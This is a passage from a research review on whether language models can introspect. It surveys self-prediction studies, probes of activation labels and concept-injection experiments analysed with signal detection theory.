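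Passing such tests still wouldn't be conclusive. Singh and colleagues would also want the model to use the information for something else, such as hedging an answer when its processing has gone wrong. They offer no decisive test for a second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

The third case is a model that predicts its answer by computing it. Someone asks for the second letter of the word the model would say after "Near the summits of Mount". The model internally computes "Fuji" and reports "u". Comșa and Shanahan mention internal simulation of one's likely actions as one possible form of introspection. Singh and colleagues accept that such a model has privileged access, because an outsider who sees only the prompt doesn't know that this model would say "Fuji". They deny that it needs a second-order representation, since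 it could find the second letter of "Fuji" the same way it would for any other word.

An outsider with a copy of the model can run it on the prompt and read the answer, probably without using more computation. Self-simulation should therefore not meet Song and colleagues' definition, by the reasoning they apply to temperature. Yet they cite as evidence of privileged access an experiment whose results self-simulation could explain.

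| Case | Accurate and caused by the state | Better than an outsider at equal cost | Lindsey's four criteria | Privileged access and second-order representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "the ocean" | No | No | No | No |
| Norm above a threshold | Yes | Only if outsiders can't read activations | First three met, fourth in doubt | Not shown |
| Simulates its own answer | Yes | Only if outsiders can't run the model | First three met, fourth in doubt | Not shown |
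| Infers temperature from its text | Yes | No | No | No |

### Another model as the observer

Nisbett and Wilson's observers had only a general description of the situation, but researchers studying models can give the observer far more information. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model on thousands of facts about a second model, then tested whether the first could predict the second as well as the second predicted itself.

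Binder and colleagues asked language models to predict features of their own short answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the next number in a sequence would be even or what the second character of a reply would be. They scored each prediction by giving the model the actual prompt in a separate conversation and comparing its answer with the prediction. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. At first, their predictions were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt that weren't in those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

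The observer received the same number and mix of examples about its target.

| Target | Accuracy of the target predicting itself | Accuracy of the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the advantage can't be due to one of them being more capable. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so a lack of data doesn't explain the advantage either.

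The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were. If a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training Llama on itself reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training the observer on Llama's answers reduced it only to 21.3.

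In another test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

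The advantage was only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5. The models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from self-simulation. This would fit the failures on long answers, because a model can't compute a whole story internally before it writes the first word.

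*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that the observer was a very different model from the subject. Llama may predict Llama better than GPT-4o can because the same tendencies produce both Llama's guesses and its answers. The best observer would therefore be a model almost identical to the subject.

The study compared 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, some of which differed only in the random weights they started training from. It used pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct measure of a model's preference was log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability the model gives each sentence. To measure the reported preference, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities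 of the answers "1" and "2". They then correlated every model's reported preferences with every model's direct preferences, including its own. If models have privileged access, a model's reports should match its own probabilities better than similarity between models alone would predict.

They found no such effect. A model's reported preferences matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but showed no additional match with its own. Once the analysis accounted for similarity, reports matched unrelated models slightly better than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result for Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

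The models did well at picking the grammatical sentence, so they weren't simply confused by the questions. But the correlations between reports and probabilities never exceeded .25, even when both came from the same model, which left little room for models to show an advantage in reporting on themselves. Comparing a model with its twin is also a very demanding test, because two identical models would give the same reports about each other as about themselves even if both consulted their activations. Failing to beat a twin therefore doesn't show that a model lacks access to its states, although beating one would be strong evidence of such access.

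The two studies are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without such training. Singh and colleagues add that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity. Binder and colleagues have good evidence that a model can learn to use something an observer lacks, but that advantage could be just the ability to compute its own answer.

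### Labels computed from activations

Other researchers tried to test models' access to their activations directly, by asking the models to predict labels that the experimenter had computed from those activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed the idea from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to regulate it.

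Ji-An and colleagues showed a model a series of labelled sentences and had it predict the label of another. Their materials included sentences about everyday morality, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated". In one version, they trained a probe on the model's activations to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, then used its output to label each new sentence 0 or 1. In another, they labelled sentences by their position along a principal component, a direction along which the activations vary a great deal. The model often succeeded, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

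But a model can do well on the first version by noticing that the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts. Similarly, people could correctly predict on nearly every trial whether a brain area that responds to faces will become active in their own scans by checking whether the picture shows a face.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction in the model's activations. This direction still gives each new sentence a definite label, and a model that could read it could predict the labels perfectly. In Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

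For the principal components, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors at layer 0, before the model has combined any information across words. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, so the models could have succeeded using only information about which words were in the sentence.

The shuffled-label result has another possible explanation. Ji-An and colleagues argue that models can monitor only some directions in their activations, and they note that subjects in neuroscience experiments also learn to control some patterns of brain activity more easily than others. A model with limited access might fail on an arbitrary direction, but the words alone can still explain the original success.

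Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues used labels with a more interesting meaning in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models false statements that conflicted with what the models had learned in training, such as that Rome is the capital of France. To measure how strongly an answer such as "Paris" was present, they patched activations from the model's reply into a second prompt that asked the model to describe what the patched state represented. The "belief dominance" of Paris was the share of activations, across layers and tokens, that made the model mention Paris. They sorted the scores into three levels and asked the model to predict the level after seeing 30 labelled examples.

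Singh and colleagues again trained classifiers on layer-0 vectors, this time for just two names. The classifiers' input left out the sentence with the false claim, so nothing in it indicated a conflict. On test sets with equal numbers of each level, where guessing gives 33%, the classifiers did at least as well as the models.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
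|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer ("France", "Rome") | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and the false answer ("Paris", "Rome") | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

The table shows that the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' accuracy. The classifiers aren't necessarily better learners than the models, because they had far more training examples (half of a set of 900). Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on how common the names are, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably.

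Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues anticipated this kind of worry. They injected a vector for the false answer and found that the model's predictions shifted in the right direction, which they took as preliminary evidence of monitoring. The shift shows that the vector affected the report, but if the model estimated belief dominance from its representation of "Rome", changing that representation would change the estimate even if the model never used the strength of the belief. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found a similar problem, in which accurate reports relied on signals that merely correlated with the one the model was supposed to report. Training on interventions reduced this reliance.

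Steinmetz Yalon and her co-author Mor Geva shared their data with Singh and colleagues and discussed the method with them, but this doesn't mean they accept the criticism. Singh and colleagues claim only that the published results don't require privileged access, and a better version of either experiment might produce results that do.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a version for the related claim that models can control their activations. In the earlier work, a model could raise a "morality" score by writing a kinder sentence. Aoki and colleagues made the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave it only its score after each turn, without telling it what the score measured. The score came from a probe, for instance one for positive sentiment. Across four models and three datasets, some effects were statistically significant, but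 they were small and inconsistent. In one set of results, positivity rose similarly whether the score rewarded it, punished it or was random. This is evidence against reliable control, but a model might be able to read a state even if it can't learn to change that state from 50 scores.

Concept injection avoids the problem with the labels, because a classifier that sees only the text can't identify which trials had an injection. Singh and colleagues agree that this meets the requirement for privileged access, though the models they tested also reported injected thoughts when only the prompt had been manipulated. This still leaves the case of the threshold rule, where a model detects some simple effect of the injection and reports it.

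That possibility is realistic, because injections leave traces that are easy to detect. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the internal representation of one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers released versions saved during training. In an early version, a simple probe located the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of the base model's training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Even with random weights, before any training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues don't know whether the trained model uses the trace that their probe found, but the model may need only a trace that existed before training to name the right sentence.

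## Measuring detection of injected concepts with psychophysical methods

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how well people detect weak stimuli, such as faint lights and quiet sounds. Its methods suit concept injection because the experimenter knows which trials contained an injection and how strong it was. They also give separate measures of how well a model can tell an injection from no injection and how readily it says "yes", which a single accuracy figure mixes together.

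### Lindsey's detection experiment

Most later work starts from an experiment in which Lindsey asked Claude models whether they noticed an injected concept. To make a vector for each word, Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activations at one layer just before the model replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words.

In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector at a chosen strength to the layer it came from, from the line break before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, Lindsey used the same prompt without adding the vector.

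Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, and named the right concept, with the yes coming before the concept's name. The order matters because a model can also notice an injection by reading what it has already written. In one reply, the tested model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then reversed its denial.

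Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting. For Opus 4.1, that was an injection strength of 2 at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Its detection rate was still 18% when the prompt allowed it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it probably wasn't claiming detections just to mention the word.

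The 20% comes from the best of many combinations of layer and strength, and picking the best result tends to overstate the true rate. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) corrected for this in a test of models that process images as well as text. The setting was chosen using 50 concepts, and the rate of detecting and naming the concept was 38% on those and 33% on 100 new ones. Searches up to October 2026 found no published detection rate for a frontier model released that year, so Lindsey's figures remain the main ones for commercial models.

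### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such experiments, assumes that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence. The amount varies but is higher on average when there is a signal. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. Saying yes when there is a signal is a hit, and saying yes without one is a false alarm.

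Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, in standard deviations. The criterion's position, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between those averages, so a positive c means that the observer is reluctant to say yes. With a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1.

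Consider two invented models, one cautious and one bold.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 1% | −0.842 | −2.326 | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| Bold | 60% | 11% | 0.253 | −1.227 | 1.48 | 0.49 |

The bold model detects three times as many injections but is no better at telling injections from controls. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives a real example from a test of whether models call a software tool when they should. Two small models had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), although one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

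Lindsey's result looks like the cautious model's, but d′ is hard to estimate because there were no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n controls is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest plausible rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 50 controls and 3.0% for 100. With a hit rate of 20%, d′ would be about 1.0 if the false-alarm rate were 3.0% and 2.2 if it were 0.1%.

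The formula breaks down when there are no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers often get around this by adding half a false alarm to the count and one to the number of trials. But with 20% hits and no false alarms, this correction gives a d′ of 1.5 after 50 controls and 2.4 after 1,000, even if the model hasn't changed. It is better to run many controls and report the range. *Did I See It or Think It?* used 972 controls and found false alarms on 0.3% of them.

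Lindsey also counted an answer as a failure if the model said yes but named the wrong concept. Such an answer would be a hit in a test of detection alone, so using Lindsey's 20% for H probably understates the models' sensitivity.

Lindsey reports both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate for a different prompt. Asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" with no explanation of the set-up, Opus 4.1 answered yes on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, which gives a d′ of 0.64 and a c of 0.52. The criterion was far more lenient than under the main prompt and sensitivity was probably lower, though the sample was only 50 trials. Only two of the model's answers hinted at the injected concept.

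*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared seven prompts on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. One prompt included a false statement that only 20% of trials had an injection and an instruction to be conservative. Psychologists use similar instructions, or payments for hits and fines for false alarms, to move a person's criterion. With this prompt, both models still detected some injections and gave no false alarms. A prompt that left out the set-up and another that used the term "strong associations" for injections produced more false alarms and fewer hits. A change of criterion alone would move both rates in the same direction, so it can't explain this result.

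In the same study, the base version of Gemma showed zero sensitivity to injections. It claimed to detect one on 42.3% of control trials and on about 40% of injection trials. It would seem twice as good as Opus 4.1 if judged by the second figure alone.

### A push towards "yes"

Psychologists use trials without a stimulus, called catch trials, to catch people who say yes regardless. These trials measure the criterion, or willingness to say yes, only when there is no stimulus. This is enough in most human experiments, since a faint tone shouldn't make someone more willing to say yes to questions in general, but an injected vector could have that effect on a model. Dong and colleagues moved models' criteria by adding a direction to their activations, with no significant change in sensitivity. If a concept vector has a similar side effect, the model will say yes more often on injection trials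 even if it never gives a false alarm on the controls.

Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of yes answers didn't rise. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a finer measure, the logit for "YES" minus the logit for "NO". They injected a vector while the model read one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there.

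Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a strong preference for no. Hahami and colleagues counted a detection whenever an injection raised the difference. By that measure, the model was right 97.3% of the time with the strongest injection at the first layer. But the same injection raised the difference by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the effects on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by about zero on average.

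So this model showed no sign of detection in its yes-or-no answers. Adding 3.19 to −3.96 gives −0.77, so on average it would still have answered no. The high accuracy measured how reliably an injection pushed the model towards yes.

The rate of yes answers can hide such a push. Suppose an injection adds 3 to the logit difference for every question. If the detection question starts at −2, the probability of yes rises from 12% to 73%. If "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −8, it rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, a change too small to detect reliably in 100 trials. Lindsey's control therefore rules out a tendency to answer yes to everything, but not an equal push on questions with different starting logit differences.

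*Introspection or entropy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection and offers a more specific explanation. It covers 14 open models, 50 concepts, seven layers and five injection strengths. On average, injections moved answers to the detection question no further towards yes than answers to factual questions (a difference of 0.013, with an interval from −0.138 to 0.163). But the difference varied widely between models, from 4.14 in favour of the detection question to 2.83 against it, so the average isn't evidence that every model lacks the ability to detect injections.

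The proposed explanation is that an injection makes the model less certain about everything, which shrinks any gap between "YES" and "NO". A question that starts with a strong no then appears to move towards yes. The post tests this with questions that start with a strong yes, such as "Is the Earth round?". Several models moved towards no on these questions, but others did not. Results for the reversed detection question ("Was this a control trial?") were also inconsistent. The questions followed the predicted pattern much more clearly when plotted by their starting point.

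Uncertainty alone can't explain high detection rates. If it only shrinks the gap between yes and no to zero, yes becomes as likely as no, but not more likely. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B detected injections 66.1% of the time for the group of concepts it detected best, with no false alarms under the same prompt. Comparing this rate with 50% is rough, because the researchers formed the group by its detection rate and the model answered in sentences rather than one word. The result still suggests that something besides uncertainty pushed the model towards yes.

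The same study tested whether concept vectors point in a direction that makes the model more likely to answer yes. If so, adding the difference between two concept vectors might cause a detection, but subtracting it should not. For 23.3% of pairs drawn from the well-detected concepts, adding and subtracting the difference both caused detections. This is evidence against a single yes direction, though a general disturbance of the model's activations could have the same effect.

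*Introspection or entropy?* also includes a mismatch test, in which the experimenter asks the model about one concept while injecting another. No model answered yes significantly more often when the two concepts matched. This is good evidence that the models could not identify the injected concept, but a model could detect an injection without identifying the concept and still fail this test.

One of the researchers behind *Latent Introspection* (2026) objected in the comments that the post's injections stayed on while the model answered, which adds noise and makes the model more likely to output the concept's name. *Latent Introspection* switched the injection off before the model answered. It found a detection rate of 39.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.8% when the prompt explained how detection might work.

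Results on other large open models conflict. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, another LessWrong post, reports no successes in 400 injection trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found some detection even after controlling for a push towards answering yes, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the Llama post pointed out that only someone at Anthropic could run the mismatch test on Claude.

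### Forced choice

Psychologists can avoid a yes bias by using a forced-choice test instead of a yes-or-no question. A person listens during two intervals, one of which contains a tone, and says which one contained the tone. A general inclination to say yes doesn't help them choose correctly. A preference for the first interval can still affect the results, so experimenters put the tone in each interval equally often.

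Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two tests of this kind. In the first, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. They wrote the start of its answer ("Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE") and compared the logits for the ten numbers, using each sentence as the target in turn. The model was correct as much as 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

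In the second test, Hahami and colleagues injected both of two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again, and corrected for the model's preference between "1" and "2". The model was right 83% of the time when the strengths were 3 and 7. For two alternatives, d′ is √2 × z(proportion correct), so this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35. The model could therefore use information about the injections when asked to compare them, although it had shown no sensitivity in the yes-or-no test.

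This is much better evidence than the 97.3%, but it may still be biased. An injection may make a sentence stand out so much that the model would pick it in answer to almost any question. Asking which sentence is longest, for instance, would show whether the model picks the altered one anyway. The injections did make sentences stand out inside the model. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at one layer, all 32 attention heads in the next layer, the parts that gather information from earlier tokens, attended most to the altered sentence out of five. They conclude that the model uses general-purpose mechanisms for this, rather than circuits specialised for introspection.

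The model succeeded only when the concept was injected in early layers. Hahami and colleagues think that later injections leave too few layers to turn the injected signal into an answer, and that the network also dampens the disturbance. This seems plausible, but their vectors all had the same length before being multiplied by the injection strength. Activations usually get longer in later layers, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller disturbance relative to them. A weaker stimulus may therefore explain part of the decline.

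### Injection strength as stimulus intensity

A psychometric function gives the probability of detection at each intensity of a stimulus. It typically starts at the false-alarm rate, rises in an S-shaped curve and levels off near 100%. The threshold is the intensity at an agreed point on the curve, often halfway up. A good experiment on concept injection would test many injection strengths, including zero, and report the whole curve.

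An injection strength of 2 doesn't mean the same thing in every experiment, because Hahami and colleagues gave their vectors a standard length, while others multiply vectors whose lengths differ. Even a standard length wouldn't make all concepts equally detectable. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, at one layer and strength, Gemma 3 27B detected 242 of 500 concepts at least 32% of the time and the other 258 less often. A curve averaged across concepts may therefore not describe any of them. For example, if half the concepts had a threshold of 1 and half had a threshold of 4, the average curve would level off at 50% between those strengths, as if the model were unsure about every concept.

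McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, solved this by setting the strength separately for each feature. They steered models off topic during explanations and counted how often a model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again. They chose each strength so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. Llama 3.3 70B then made more than one attempt in 7.4% of answers. When every feature had the same strength, the highest rate was 2.7%, because any one strength was too high for some features and too low for others. Self-correction isn't the same as detection, and McKenzie and colleagues found that it depended largely on the off-topic text the model had already written. But a common strength causes the same problem when measuring detection.

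### Models trained to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report injections and tested them on 121 concepts absent from the training examples. Half of the training examples about injections paired a concept vector with the correct answer. The rest had no injection, a random vector, or a prompt that suggested the wrong concept.

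| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm in the main test's 125 trials without an injection, though a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.4% is still plausible. In a further test that varied which token received the injection, Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%. Gemma also claimed to detect random vectors 6% of the time.

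Gemma's detection rate was 0% at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2, so its threshold is just below 1. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had predicted a sharp rise using signal detection theory. For an ideal observer that knows which vector to look for, the signal-to-noise ratio, which plays the part of d′, is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where α is the strength, v is the vector and Σ describes how activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. An injection is easier to detect in a direction that normally varies little. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 4 in another, moving them by 2 gives a ratio of 2 in the first and only 0.5 in the second.

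The measured curve is steeper than this formula allows. If the criterion stays fixed, the hit rates at strengths 1 and 2 imply a ratio of 1.40 at strength 1. The formula would then predict 29% detection at strength 0.5 and false alarms on about 10% of trials, but the model showed neither. Differences between concepts should make the average curve shallower, so they can't explain the steepness. The trained model seems to ignore weak evidence, which the formula doesn't account for.

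The formula is better at predicting that direction matters. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested vectors made in other ways, all of the same length. Those that pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors set off the detector at least 64% of the time, and the others did so less than 10% of the time. The training therefore taught Gemma to recognise a family of vectors rather than to notice any disturbance. Over the layers after the injection, the effects of different concepts gradually turned towards a shared direction. When the researchers added the predicted end result at the last layer, the probability that Gemma reported a detection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a normal injection.

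Like a probe, a trained detector shows that the information is present, but not that an untrained model uses it. The training also lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Detecting injections did not help models resist them. When the researchers used vectors to push models towards wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded more often in all five trained models they tested than in the untrained versions. They think this is partly because the untrained models more often produced nonsense instead of the wrong answer.

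### Where the comparison with a human observer fails

A brighter light is usually easier to see and doesn't stop a person from answering, but a strong injection can garble a model's answer, so the detection rate rises with injection strength and then falls. Suppose a model receives 100 strong injections and answers yes after 30, no after 10 and with nonsense after 60. Lindsey's grading would count the nonsense as failures, for a detection rate of at most 30%. Discarding the nonsense would raise the rate to 75%, but that rate would cover only the injections that did the least damage. Neither figure belongs on an ordinary psychometric curve, so researchers should report the share of incoherent answers at each strength.

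The variation also has different sources in people and models. A person who is played the same faint tone twice may detect it only once because their nervous system is noisy. A model's activations are nearly identical when it reads the same text with the same injection twice. Its answer can still vary at temperatures above zero, because the program then picks tokens at random. Changing the temperature may seem to make the model more or less cautious without affecting what it detects.

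But temperature also changes d′. Dividing the logits by the temperature T raises the odds of yes to the power 1/T. The cautious model's odds of yes are 1 to 4 after an injection and 1 to 99 without one. The results below assume that all injection trials are alike, all controls are alike, and the model can answer only yes or no.

| Temperature | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
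| 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.01% | 2.15 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 33% | 9.1% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The activations before the answer are the same in all three rows, so the changes in d′ come entirely from how the program picks a word. Experiments at different temperatures are therefore not directly comparable, and it's safer to compare the logits. Lindsey's main trials used a temperature of 1.

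*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the same idea on factual questions. Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights answered the questions at seven temperatures, and Cacioli measured how well the probability a model assigned to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones. Raising the temperature moved the criterion, as expected, but it also improved the separation in every condition. The models didn't know more at high temperatures, since they gave fewer correct answers. The temperature had changed the answers themselves, so the model was no longer judging the same material. The effect was in the opposite direction from that in the invented example because Cacioli measured confidence in answers the model had generated, not yes-or-no answers about a fixed state.

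Cacioli also found that the evidence varied by different amounts for right and wrong answers, whereas the formulas for d′ and c assume equal variation. Under that assumption, when an observer changes only its criterion, z(H) should rise by one for each rise of one in z(F). In Cacioli's data it rose by about 0.5 to 0.9. If it rose by 0.6 for injections, the cautious model would reach a hit rate of only 43%, not 60%, when its false-alarm rate matched the bold model's 11%. Its calculated d′ would fall from 1.48 to 1.04 even though only its criterion had changed.

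Experimenters need false-alarm rates at several levels of caution to find the real figure for injections, but they can't get these from a model that never gives a false alarm. They could instead ask the model to rate from 1 to 10 how confident it is that an injection took place, then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates at each cut-off.

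## Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

A woman leaves her house feeling that she has forgotten something. She thinks of her keys but finds them in her pocket, and remembers on the bus that she left the oven on. She was right that she had forgotten something, though she first guessed wrong about what it was. The feeling may have come from knowledge about the oven that she couldn't yet put into words. Or it may have told her only that something was wrong, and she filled in the content afterwards.

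The psychologist Asher Koriat studied a similar case, the feeling of knowing, which people have when they can't recall a name but are sure they would recognise it. Koriat argued that people infer that they know the name from cues, such as how familiar the question sounds, rather than by sensing the memory itself. Singh and colleagues cite his work as a warning that people's apparent insight into their own memory can come from such shallow cues. A feeling based on familiarity can often be right, since people tend to know more about familiar subjects, but it contains no information about the missing name.

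Experimenters can use concept injection to test detection (whether a model reports that its state was altered) separately from identification (whether it names the injected concept), because they know both that the state changed and which concept they injected. Lindsey's grading required both detection and identification, so a model that could only detect injections would have scored zero.

### Qwen's wrong guesses

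Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (also circulated as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*), scored whether a model detected a disturbance separately from whether it identified the content. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 other nouns. For Qwen, they injected each of the 821 concepts at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials.

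Qwen claimed to detect an injection on up to 53.9% of trials and named the right concept on up to 13.9%. The two rates peaked at different layers. Neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none. These rates exclude incoherent answers, which matters most for Llama, since only about 5% of its answers were coherent at some of the included settings. The naming rate is also generous, because the model that graded the answers had instructions to accept anything in the same general area of meaning, such as "weather" for "lightning".

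When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 wrong guesses). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen comes close to the invented model that says "the ocean" in response to any disturbance. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the model had partial knowledge of the content, its mistakes should resemble the injected concept, as when someone who can't quite recall "trumpet" says "trombone".

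Lederman and Mahowald think the models fall back on typical words. This fits Qwen, which answers "apple" with a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's probability of answering "apple" on the same prompt is 0.01%, and "apple" is still its most common wrong guess. Qwen's probability of "apple" was also tiny throughout the network when it read the detection prompt without an injection.

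One of their control questions suggests another explanation. When asked "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", Qwen said no without an injection but yes on 22.7% of trials with one, although the injected concepts were words such as "editor" and "situation". Disturbing Qwen may itself make it more likely to mention fruit. In that case, "apple" is an effect of the injection rather than a guess to fill a gap, but it still doesn't indicate which concept the experimenters injected.

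### Separating the name from the detection

Tests usually leave the injection on while the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald tried switching it off once Qwen had read the prompt. Detection rates hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was in layers 50 to 90. There was no significant change for layers 20 to 40. So in later layers, at least, many of the correct names depended on the vector still pushing the model towards the word as it wrote.

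They also measured when the names appeared, using injections at layers 20 to 35. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, whether they were "apple" or something else. Correct names came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and after about 43 words when it was at layer 35. In a second analysis, they graded each answer word by word, and the first word often showed whether Qwen was claiming a detection.

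The order of detection and naming is weak evidence, because the prompt includes the question "Do you detect an injected thought?" before the question about what the thought is. The delay between wrong and right names is more interesting, since the wording of the prompt doesn't explain it. During those 43 words, the vector has many chances to affect what Qwen writes, and Qwen can read what it has written. Experimenters could check whether that text is enough to identify the concept by showing the first 40 words to a copy of Qwen with no injection and asking it to guess.

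In another experiment, the researchers changed the model's first reply, which comes before the question, from the usual "Ok." to the name of the concept, such as "Blood." This helped the injected models name the concept but did not help them detect the injection. They designed this experiment to test an explanation in which the models never consult their own states.

### Asking about another model

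A model steered with a "blood" vector assigns more probability to text about blood, so it may find an ordinary conversation improbable. It might then infer that something has happened to it, much as a drunk person might infer that he is drunk because the room seems to spin. Lederman and Mahowald call this probability matching.

To test whether the model was simply judging how strange the text looked, the experimenters told it that it would read a conversation between a researcher and another AI model, then asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into that other model. The other model was fictional and said only "Ok.", so nothing in the conversation could justify a yes. The experimenters injected the vector into the model that was reading. If that model had simply been judging the text, it should have said yes as often as when the question was about itself.

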